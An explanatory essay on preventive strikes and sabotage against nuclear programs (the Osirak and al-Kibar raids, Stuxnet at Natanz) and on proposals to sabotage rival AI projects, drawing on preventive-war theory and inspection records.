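# Preventive strikes on nuclear programs and proposals to sabotage rival AI projects

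## Why would a state attack another's nuclear or AI program instead of bargaining with it?

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability that may later pose a threat. States have struck nuclear programs this way several times. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges in Iran around 2010. The same two countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026.

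Since 2023 some writers have proposed treating artificial intelligence projects similarly. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, either to escape human control or to give its owner decisive power over everyone else. Some want governments to be ready to destroy data centers that violate an international agreement. Others think rival powers will sabotage each other's projects anyway, and propose a deterrence regime, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), based on that expectation.

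If two governments could foresee how a fight over a nuclear or AI program would end, they could agree to roughly that outcome beforehand and avoid the damage. The theory of preventive war mostly explains why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of deterrence

A state launches a preemptive strike when it believes an enemy attack is imminent and wants to strike first. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), a study for the American research institute RAND, gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetype. A state attacks preventively when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. The study's classic examples are the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

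International law accepts preemption as self-defense but usually rejects prevention, so governments have a motive to call their preventive attacks preemptive. The 2002 US National Security Strategy did this, and the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray criticized officials and analysts for confusing the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, still warns of "pre-emptive war" in the run-up to superintelligence, though such a war would be preventive on the usual definition.

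Attacks also differ in how openly the attacker acts. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage, by malware, insiders, faulty parts or explosives. A kinetic strike uses bombs, missiles or drones. Karl Mueller writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that the United States might never learn who was behind a quieter attack. However, an attack small enough to hide may also do less harm.

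A state that fears such attacks can try to deter them by denial, making them unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, threatening to retaliate afterwards. Denial relies on hardened buildings, decoys, air defenses and spare capacity, all of which the defender must fund in advance. It deters poorly when an attack takes few resources to attempt, as some hacking does, because the attempt may be worth making even at very long odds. Punishment takes few resources until the defender has to carry it out. But it depends on credibility and attribution, so it may fail if the attacker doubts that the victim would retaliate or expects that the victim will never learn who attacked.

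### The treaty and the two routes to a bomb

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sorts its members into two classes. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, the treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. That right has caused much of the later trouble, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel.

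The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. Members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any state not recognized as a nuclear power unless safeguards cover the material. The treaty does little else about outsiders. A member can leave by giving three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating the same step, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty sets no penalty for leaving or cheating. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security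 Council, where the five recognized nuclear powers each hold a veto. The treaty does not authorize force against a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement or leaves it and keeps developing what the agreement restricts.

The hard part of building a bomb is getting the explosive material. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one weapon is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope U-235.

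Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors from U-238, the isotope that makes up most natural uranium. When a U-238 atom absorbs a neutron in a running reactor, it decays within days into plutonium-239. Operators then remove the fuel, which is highly radioactive, and dissolve it in acid behind thick shielding to extract the plutonium. A reactor makes up to about one gram per day for each megawatt of heat, so a 40-megawatt reactor running for 250 days can make about 10 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. The reactor takes years to build, cannot be moved, gives off heat, and needs a cooling system that is visible in satellite images.

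Engineers use centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of U-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent U-235, power reactors typically use 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually use about 90 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upward. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in tall, fast cylinders, where the heavier U-238 drifts toward the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so they link thousands in chains. About 5,000 early-model centrifuges can enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in a year. Roughly nine tenths of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent, which is why a stock of partly enriched uranium alarms other governments.

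A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor because it uses modest amounts of power and fits in a tunnel. But it depends on uranium mines, a plant that makes the gas it enriches, and workshops that make the rotors. A hall for thousands of centrifuges is also a large construction project, and foreign intelligence services have found such halls before they were finished.

### The parts of an AI project

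A frontier AI project, one that trains models at the edge of current capability, also has large sites, as well as some very small parts. The largest part is compute, the chips used to train and run models. The most advanced chips come mainly from a handful of factories in Taiwan. Developers install them by the hundred thousand in data centers, which are warehouse-like buildings. Companies are now building sites that draw a gigawatt or more, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The substations and cooling plants these sites need are hard to conceal, and most owners announce the sites publicly.

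Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An AI project also depends on researchers who know which methods work and why. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists all of these as possible targets, along with power lines, chip factories and even investors.

Wrecking a centrifuge hall destroys the centrifuges, and enriched uranium can't be copied. An AI model's weights can be, so they survive an attack on a data center if a copy exists elsewhere. The attack would destroy expensive chips but not the researchers' knowledge. A nuclear weapons program also normally belongs to one government, whereas several competing companies develop AI in the United States.

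### Why a bargain can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard treatment of the problem, the political scientist James Fearon examined why rational governments would fight when both could do better by dividing the stakes. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and has reason to bluff about both, so neither can trust what the other says. Another, which applies even when nobody hides anything, is that a state that is growing stronger may be unable to commit itself to a bargain, because no court or police force will hold it to its word once it can demand more.

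Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. Both value each year at 0.9 of the year before, so owning the whole stake forever is worth 10. Today the rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war. Next year a new weapon will permanently raise that chance to 70 percent. War lowers each side's payoff by 2, and the winner keeps the whole stake forever.

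If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, and its rival can expect 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. War would destroy 4 of the 10, so many deals would leave both states better off than fighting. A permanent 60–40 split, for example, would give them 6 and 4.

Next year, the declining state could expect only 1 from a war, so the rising state can demand 90 percent of the stake. The remaining 0.1 a year is also worth 1, so the declining state has no reason to fight. Both governments can foresee this. The most the rising state can offer today is all of this year's stake, worth 1, plus 10 percent of the stake in each later year, worth 0.9 today.

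| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 5 | 1 |
| Yield, with the best terms the rising state can offer today | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| A 60–40 split that both keep forever | 6 | 4 |

Both states would be better off in the last row than in the first, but they cannot get there, so the declining state attacks. Fearon's general condition for such an attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on the following year. Here the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02, so the condition holds.

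Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that such wars are mainly about power and that specific quarrels are secondary. A state that sees a rival nearing the bomb can reason this way without believing that the rival would ever use it.

A smaller shift in power can prevent the war. If the rising state's chances went only from 30 to 33 percent, yielding would be worth about 5.2 to the declining state, and fighting still 5. Powell (2006) found that one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, was behind preventive war and the other commitment problems that Fearon had described separately. A rising state can compensate its rival in advance for a small loss, but not for a huge one. The prospect of a more damaging war can also keep the peace. Once the damage to the declining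 state would exceed 6, it does better to take this year's stake and lose everything afterwards than to fight, and a nuclear reply would surely do more damage than that. Fearon also noted that the rising state can limit the sources of its new strength, and may want to if that spares it an attack. A verified cap on enrichment or AI training would be such a limit.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add that preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. If everyone could see a military build-up that takes time to produce benefits, the rising state would know that it would be attacked before it gained them, and would not start. This fits nuclear programs well, since states claim that their programs are peaceful. It fits AI less neatly, because companies build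 data centers openly, for commercial reasons that would hold even without any military benefit, while the capabilities of the models inside stay hidden.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect from it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks that Washington or Beijing might fear subjugation if the other seemed close to superintelligence, and notes that great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars. Fearon doubts that the shift would be so large. In his own chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above human level across most tasks, would not let anyone safely disarm or conquer a state with well-protected nuclear forces. If he is right, the jump in the example is far too big for the United States and China. Mueller responds that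 leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, though most of the sabotage proposals address the second case.

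### What an attacker has to get right

Even a government that accepts this logic has to know what its rival is doing. For a preventive attack, this mostly means predicting the rival's capabilities and intentions some years ahead, as Mueller, Castillo and colleagues point out. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how wrong such judgments can be, since Iraq turned out to have no large chemical or biological arsenal and no substantial nuclear weapons program.

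The attacker must also be able to reach the target. Rivals learn from earlier attacks, and after the Osirak strike Iraq became very good at making its programs harder to hit. An AI project can be attacked at more points than a nuclear program, and guarding only some of them may do the defender little good. The American AI sector is so large and varied, however, that a single attack is unlikely to cripple it.

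The damage also has to delay the rival for long enough, because an air raid or a computer virus does not settle the matter for good, as a war does in Fearon's model. Suppose the declining state in the example holds 60 percent of the stake today and would keep 10 percent after the shift. Each year of delay then saves it half of that year's stake. A raid that brought it the same losses as the full war would have to set the rival back about six years to be worthwhile, but less than two years would be enough if the losses were a quarter as large. Sabotage can thus make sense where a war would not, provided that the losses it brings stay small.

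Whether the attacker avoids serious losses depends on how the victim responds. The victim may retaliate against something other than the attacker's own nuclear or AI program, and Mueller thinks it would probably have to threaten more than a like-for-like response to deter an attack at all. When Israel bombed Osirak, it knew Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either could retaliate with them if the other attacked its AI project.

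## What did bombing the Iraqi and Syrian reactors achieve?

Israeli airstrikes destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor on 7 June 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor on 6 September 2007. Neither reactor had started running, and Israel lost no aircraft. Iraq then built a secret weapons program far larger than anything it had before, while Syria, as far as inspectors have found, never resumed its own. Al-Kibar is therefore a better example for advocates of preventive strikes than Osirak, which they usually cite.

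### How dangerous was Osirak?

Iraq signed the NPT in 1969 and began to consider a bomb around 1971 because it feared Israel's arsenal. In late 1974 it opened talks with France about a gas-graphite reactor, a type that runs on natural uranium and makes plutonium efficiently. Such a reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell a 70-megawatt research reactor and a small companion reactor. The core of the larger one would sit in a pool of ordinary water. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

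The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the Osiraq reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The fuel that France first promised was 93 percent U-235, so it contained very little U-238 to convert into plutonium. Iraqi engineers would have had to add their own uranium. They could have replaced some of the neutron reflectors with 15 to 20 uranium elements, then surrounded the core with a blanket of more uranium. Even then, the reactor's ordinary water would have absorbed some of the neutrons that would otherwise make plutonium.

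Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made if nobody had stopped it. The last column of the table compares these estimates with the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kilograms per bomb.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983, without a uranium blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
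| CIA, 1983, with a uranium blanket | 10 kg | about 10 months |

Analysts at the US Congressional Research Service were even more skeptical and thought a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The CIA's analysts doubted that Iraq could build the blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

So the danger depended mostly on whether Iraq could cheat under inspection. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, its engineers would have had to make about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the pool. Each rod was a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. French technicians worked at the site, filed daily reports, and had a contractual right to stay until 1989. IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have covered the pool between visits. Making plutonium would also have used up fuel faster than research would, and France,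 which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress after the raid that these checks would probably fail. Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for a few months in 1980, or black out the reactor hall, citing air defense, as it did in January 1981. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote in 1998 that the Iraqis had expected to fool the cameras and move uranium between visits. In 2003, however, he told an interviewer that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

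Reiter's argument is strong for the early 1980s but weaker for the years after that, because it depends heavily on France, whose record was mixed. France had refused to sell the gas-graphite reactor, and in the late 1970s it tried to switch Iraq to a new fuel, called Caramel, that contained only about 7 percent U-235 and could not be used in a bomb. Iraq objected, Caramel was not yet commercially available, and in 1980 France shipped about 12 kilograms of the 93 percent fuel after all, less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. Still, if the French technicians had left in 1989, Iraq would have had a running reactor, a trained staff and only the IAEA to watch them.

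### Sabotage, an Iranian raid and the Israeli decision

Israel began by asking France to cancel the sale, then leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press. On 6 April 1979 explosions damaged a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombs later hit the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists who worked on the project. Bennett Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, attributes this campaign to Israel and judges that it failed to stop the project. He thinks Iraq would have lost years if the explosions had destroyed the core.

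Iranian jets struck the nuclear complex next, on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran. Work stopped for around three months, but the reactor suffered no lasting damage.

Two weeks later, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, proposed an air strike to his security cabinet. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the chief of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that the strike would work, and they expected serious political damage. Begin answered that he would not allow another Holocaust, and he prevailed.

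He also wanted to act before the reactor started, because bombing a running reactor might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. (Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the wreck in 1982, thought this fear was unfounded.) Israel therefore treated the start-up date as its deadline, although even by its own estimate Iraq would then have needed to run the reactor for a year to get enough plutonium for one bomb. An attacker that fears fallout has to strike before the reactor runs, when it has the least evidence of what the reactor is for.

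On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs, destroying the main reactor in less than two minutes and killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel announced the raid the next day. The UN Security Council condemned it in Resolution 487, and the United States delayed a delivery of F-16s to Israel for some weeks. Iraq did not retaliate. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* attributes this to the war with Iran, which left Iraq no forces to spare.

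After the raid, the Israeli government declared that it would "on no account" let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against Israel. Begin meant the policy to bind his successors too, and it became known as the Begin doctrine. Under the doctrine, a hostile government that spends a decade on a reactor should expect to lose it. But this threat also gives that government a reason to hide its next attempt, as Iraq did.

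### Iraq's program before and after the raid

Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981. From 1978 onward, he told aides in private meetings that Iraq needed one to confront Israel. But he did little to get it, and he jailed two of the country's leading nuclear scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on interviews with Jafar and other new Iraqi sources, and concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons program until the attack triggered one. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience it would need if it later acquired a bigger reactor free of inspectors.

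Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a weapon earlier, to December 1979. But his source is Hamza, and the weapons analyst David Albright, Hamza's former coauthor, came to think Hamza exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer's account, in which Saddam had ambitions but no organized effort, fits the rest of the evidence better.

Soon after the raid, in September 1981, Saddam brought Jafar back to work and told him that Iraq would never hold off the Israelis "without something to deter them with." According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those numbers are suspiciously round, and Iraq's long war with Iran could have driven some of the growth, but Saddam himself cited the Israeli attack when he explained his reasons to Jafar.

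Jafar talked Saddam out of leaving the NPT. He argued that Iraq's enemies would take leaving as proof of what it was doing, so it was better to stay and learn to deceive them. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the ruined reactor and could truthfully report that nothing was happening there. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their factories, mask the heat they gave off, and build walls that would blow outward in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for repair.

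With no reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. Its scientists worked on two methods, electromagnetic separation and the gas centrifuge. In electromagnetic separation, engineers fire charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter U-235 more sharply than that of U-238, so separate collectors can catch the two isotopes. Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany. It mined its own uranium and imported more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger.

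By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a secret hall with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected to have enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright later estimated that the two methods together would have produced enough for two bombs by 1995 and about three a year by 1997.

According to The Independent (2021), the State Department's intelligence analysts called the raid a temporary setback in a classified assessment of 17 August 1981, and said it might have heightened Iraq's interest in a bomb.

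### Did the raid buy time before the 1991 war?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the attack had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, who was US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Defenders of the attack mainly argue that Saddam still had no bomb when that war began.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, says it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which turned out to be too hard. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees. She finds that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also gave the country a reason to take that route seriously. The CIA's Iraq Survey Group likewise concluded in its 2004 report that the loss of the reactor, and Iraq's failure to replace it, "compelled" the turn to secret enrichment (quoted in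 Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

Whether this amounts to a delay depends on how much plutonium Iraq would otherwise have had. Tamsett assumes 25 kilograms a year, three times Israel's own estimate and far above the others. Reiter believes inspectors and the French would have stopped any cheating, in which case Iraq would have had almost none. Iraq's designers also hadn't finished the bomb itself by 1991. They were still working on the explosive lenses that squeeze the core, the device that starts the chain reaction, and how to fit the bomb on a missile. They would have faced those problems whether the core was plutonium or uranium. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, finds no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's weapons program and thinks the raid may have sped it up.

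Tamsett also suggests that without the raid Iraq could have put its money into a secret reactor. Iraq did begin designing one in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, but dropped the project around 1988, when it had done only theoretical studies. The designers had planned to salvage pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the bombed reactor. Reiter infers that Iraq would probably not have started this project so soon, or had the parts for it, if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

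Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in August 1990 ended the program. He then ordered a crash effort to make one bomb out of the enriched fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, and it failed. American aircraft bombed the known nuclear sites in early 1991, but planners had incomplete intelligence and missed significant parts of the enrichment program. The ceasefire required Iraq to admit international inspectors, who found those parts and destroyed them.

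Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, has used this history to make a more modest defense of the raid. He argues that it only set Saddam back, but for just long enough for the Gulf War to end his nuclear program. The argument is coherent, and the reasoning in the last section partly supports it, since the raid brought Israel few immediate losses and even a short delay would have outweighed them. But nobody has shown that the raid caused such a delay. Pollack also credits the raid with the results of Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, a blunder that nobody could have predicted in 1981. If Saddam had waited until 1995 to invade, he might have had enough material for two bombs by then, from a program he had expanded because of the raid.

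Another argument for the strike is that it drew attention to Iraq's nuclear ambitions. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), a master's thesis by Peter Ford, defends the raid partly on this ground, but treats the attention as a benefit Israel could gain only once. There is little evidence that the strike increased vigilance. Iraq later bought a high-speed camera from Japan and an X-ray machine from Germany, both useful for testing bomb designs, as well as the centrifuge technology. The size of the secret program astonished the inspectors who uncovered it in 1991.

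### The reactor at al-Kibar

The reactor Israel found in Syria was much closer to what it had feared in Iraq. Early in 2007 its intelligence service, the Mossad, obtained photographs taken inside a building near the Euphrates, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. They showed a gas-graphite reactor under construction, the type France had refused to sell to Iraq. It was very similar to the one at Yongbyon where North Korea had made plutonium for its bombs. Its estimated output was about 25 megawatts of heat, enough to produce roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in 250 days of operation. Syria, an NPT member, had not told the IAEA about the reactor, so there was no inspector or foreign supplier to keep Syria from making plutonium, as the French had done at Osirak.

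Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found neither a plant for extracting the plutonium nor any work on warheads. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his agencies said it had a weapons program. Four years earlier he had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. He proposed exposing the reactor publicly and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with military force as a fallback. Olmert thought this would only give Syria time, and Israel attacked alone, shortly after midnight on 6 September.

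The two governments mostly agreed on what the building was but differed over how much proof of a weapons program an attack required. For Olmert, a reactor with no apparent civilian use was enough. He also faced the same deadline as Begin, the reactor's start-up, because a strike after that might have contaminated the Euphrates.

### Israel's silence

Begin had announced the Iraqi raid within a day, but Olmert's government said nothing about the Syrian one, and Israel's military censors let the country's journalists mention it only by citing foreign reports. Israeli planners expected that President Bashar al-Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate if he wasn't publicly humiliated. Syria played down the attack too. Its officials first complained that Israeli planes had entered Syrian airspace and dropped munitions in the desert, and Assad later described the target as an unused military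 building. To justify retaliating, he would have had to explain why the building was worth a war, and so admit that Syria had broken the NPT.

Syria did not retaliate. The silence probably helped, though Assad also had good military reasons to avoid a war with Israel, and no one outside his circle knows how much each mattered to him. The secret did not have to last long. The US government published the photographs and described the Israeli strike in April 2008, but by then the moment for an immediate response had passed, and Assad still did nothing. Israel did not formally acknowledge the raid until March 2018.

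Keeping silent about a strike works only if the target also prefers to keep quiet. Silence would have helped Israel much less in 1981, because Saddam had bought Osirak openly, under an international contract, and could present himself as the injured party.

### What inspectors found in Syria

Syrian crews bulldozed the remains within weeks and put up a new building on the site. The government let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. It then refused to let them return and denied that the destroyed building had been a reactor (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In May 2011 the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been one. The next month the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

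The investigation then stalled for more than a decade. Assad allowed some sampling in 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew him that December, and the new government opened the remaining sites. In August 2026 excavators at al-Kibar uncovered cooling infrastructure that matched a nuclear reactor. The IAEA also linked three other locations to the project. According to the Associated Press's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), Syria had intended one of them partly for "planned reprocessing activities," which means extracting plutonium from used fuel. American analysts had looked for a reprocessing plant in 2007 and found none. The discovery makes Olmert's reading more plausible, although inspectors have reported only a plan for reprocessing and not a working plant.

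The new government also led inspectors to a hidden store of about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told reporters in Liechtenstein that they had to "tear down walls" to reach it (*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) reports that about 55 tons of the uranium was in finished fuel rods that Syria had made itself. The core of the Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tons, so the rods look like a complete first load of fuel. Israel had destroyed the reactor but missed this fuel, which Assad kept hidden for 17 years.

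Grossi said that the reactor was "almost completed" in 2007 and would have been very efficient at making material for weapons, but that the intentions behind it "cannot be judged." The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* notes that some questions remain open, including how much help North Korea gave or promised with extracting plutonium. The IAEA's board declared on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

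For years, Israel watched a site that stored the leftover uranium, and it bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel later threatened to strike again if the material stayed or if the new government tried to reach it, though an American official said Israel was never on the verge of doing so. The United States brokered an agreement that brought in the IAEA. Cameras now monitor the uranium, which will stay in Syria. As in Iraq after 1991, inspectors dealt with what the bombs had missed, and they could do so only because the government was forced or willing to admit them.

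### Why did Iraq's program grow while Syria's stopped?

Ramberg argues that Syria could not rebuild. North Korea had supplied the design and much of the expertise, and Syria did not have the scientists to build another reactor alone. After its reactor was bombed, Iraq still had most of what it needed for a new program, including Jafar and his colleagues, oil revenue, and Western companies willing to sell it equipment.

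Braut-Hegghammer's more general hypothesis is that a state with very little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack, because starting again is too expensive and suppliers are wary. A state that has mastered the whole process of making fuel and bomb material is likely to rebuild quickly and with more determination. States in between could go either way. Syria fits this hypothesis well enough if judged by what it could do by itself, though not if judged by how close its reactor was to completion. Iraq should have been among the states most likely to quit, since in 1981 it had little more than an imported research reactor and a disorganized staff, but it expanded the effort many times over. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a state's security fears also affect the outcome, and Saddam had many.

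The two raids also had opposite effects on inspection. Osirak was a declared reactor with foreigners working at it. After Israel destroyed it, the French left and the IAEA had little to inspect beyond the ruins and some fuel. Hamza said afterwards that the raid had "relieved Saddam of any problems" with the treaty. The destruction of al-Kibar, which Syria had not declared, exposed a violation and started an investigation that remained open for the rest of Assad's rule. Assad could obstruct the inspectors, but he would have found it much harder to hide a second reactor from governments that now knew to look for one, and North Korea would have had to ship the parts under the same scrutiny.

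Syria showed no sign of restarting its program in the three and a half years of peace between the raid and the start of its civil war in 2011. The war would probably have ended any later attempt. There is therefore a good case that the raid stopped the program, at least for as long as Assad remained weak and watched. When Israeli officials finally acknowledged the raid, they also defended it by pointing out that the jihadist group Islamic State had captured the area where the reactor had stood in 2014. But Assad might have defended a working reactor better than an empty field, so nobody can know whether the group would have captured one.

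## What did Stuxnet and the covert campaign against Iran achieve?

Iraq's and Syria's programs each depended on a single unfinished reactor, but Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, held thousands of centrifuges in underground halls, and Iran could build more. According to the IAEA (2010), the plant began operating in February 2007. Most analysts think Israel, at first with the United States, spent much of the next 14 years sabotaging the program with malware, assassinations and explosives. Estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet, the best-documented of these attacks, range from zero to two years.

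### How the worm worked

President George W. Bush disliked both of his options, which were to back an Israeli air strike or to continue negotiations that might fail and would not reassure Israel. According to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), Bush asked for a third option, and military officials proposed a cyberattack, code-named Olympic Games.

The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet. David Sanger, a New York Times reporter who interviewed officials involved in the operation, described the attack in a radio interview published by GBH (2012). He said the attackers first sent in a small program, a "beacon," that mapped the plant's electronics and sent back the results. The Americans then built a replica of the plant at their national laboratories, attacked it, and brought back the rubble of a centrifuge that computer commands alone had destroyed.

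Plant workers probably carried the worm into Natanz without knowing it, on removable drives they had used in infected computers elsewhere. Stuxnet then looked for the particular equipment that controls the speed of centrifuge motors. A centrifuge rotor spins close to the limit its metal can bear and may shake itself apart if its speed changes too much. Stuxnet briefly ran the motors too fast, left them alone for weeks, then slowed them down. It also turned off the warnings and showed operators old readings from normal running. One official told Sanger that the aim was "to make them feel stupid." The managers blamed their own people and fired some of them.

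An earlier version of Stuxnet closed valves instead of changing the centrifuges' speeds. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates it to late 2007 and says it attacked only 6 of the 18 cascades (chains of 164 centrifuges) in a module at Natanz. An attack on that scale could have broken many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

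### What the inspectors counted

IAEA inspectors visited Natanz regularly and reported how many cascades were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum (which usually means spinning empty), and how many were out of service. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concluded from these reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Most of the trouble was in a module called A26. *The Pleasures of Self-Deception* (Jones, 2011) used the same reports to calculate how much low-enriched uranium the whole plant was producing. The table combines the two sets of numbers.

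| Date of count | A26 cascades enriching | Under vacuum | Out of service | Output of the whole plant in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 57 kg a month |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 57 kg a month |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 78 kg a month |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 81 kg a month |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 80 kg a month |

Something clearly went wrong in module A26 between November and January. Iran's centrifuges normally broke at a rate of up to 10 percent a year, but even at that rate a module of 2,952 machines would take a year to lose about 300. CBS News reported that IAEA cameras at the plant's exits recorded workers hauling out the broken machines.

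The evidence that Stuxnet was responsible is circumstantial but fairly good. The speeds written into its code closely matched the normal and maximum speeds of Iran's centrifuges. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor equipment the worm looked for. Badly made parts could also have broken the machines, though that would not explain why they took so long to fail.

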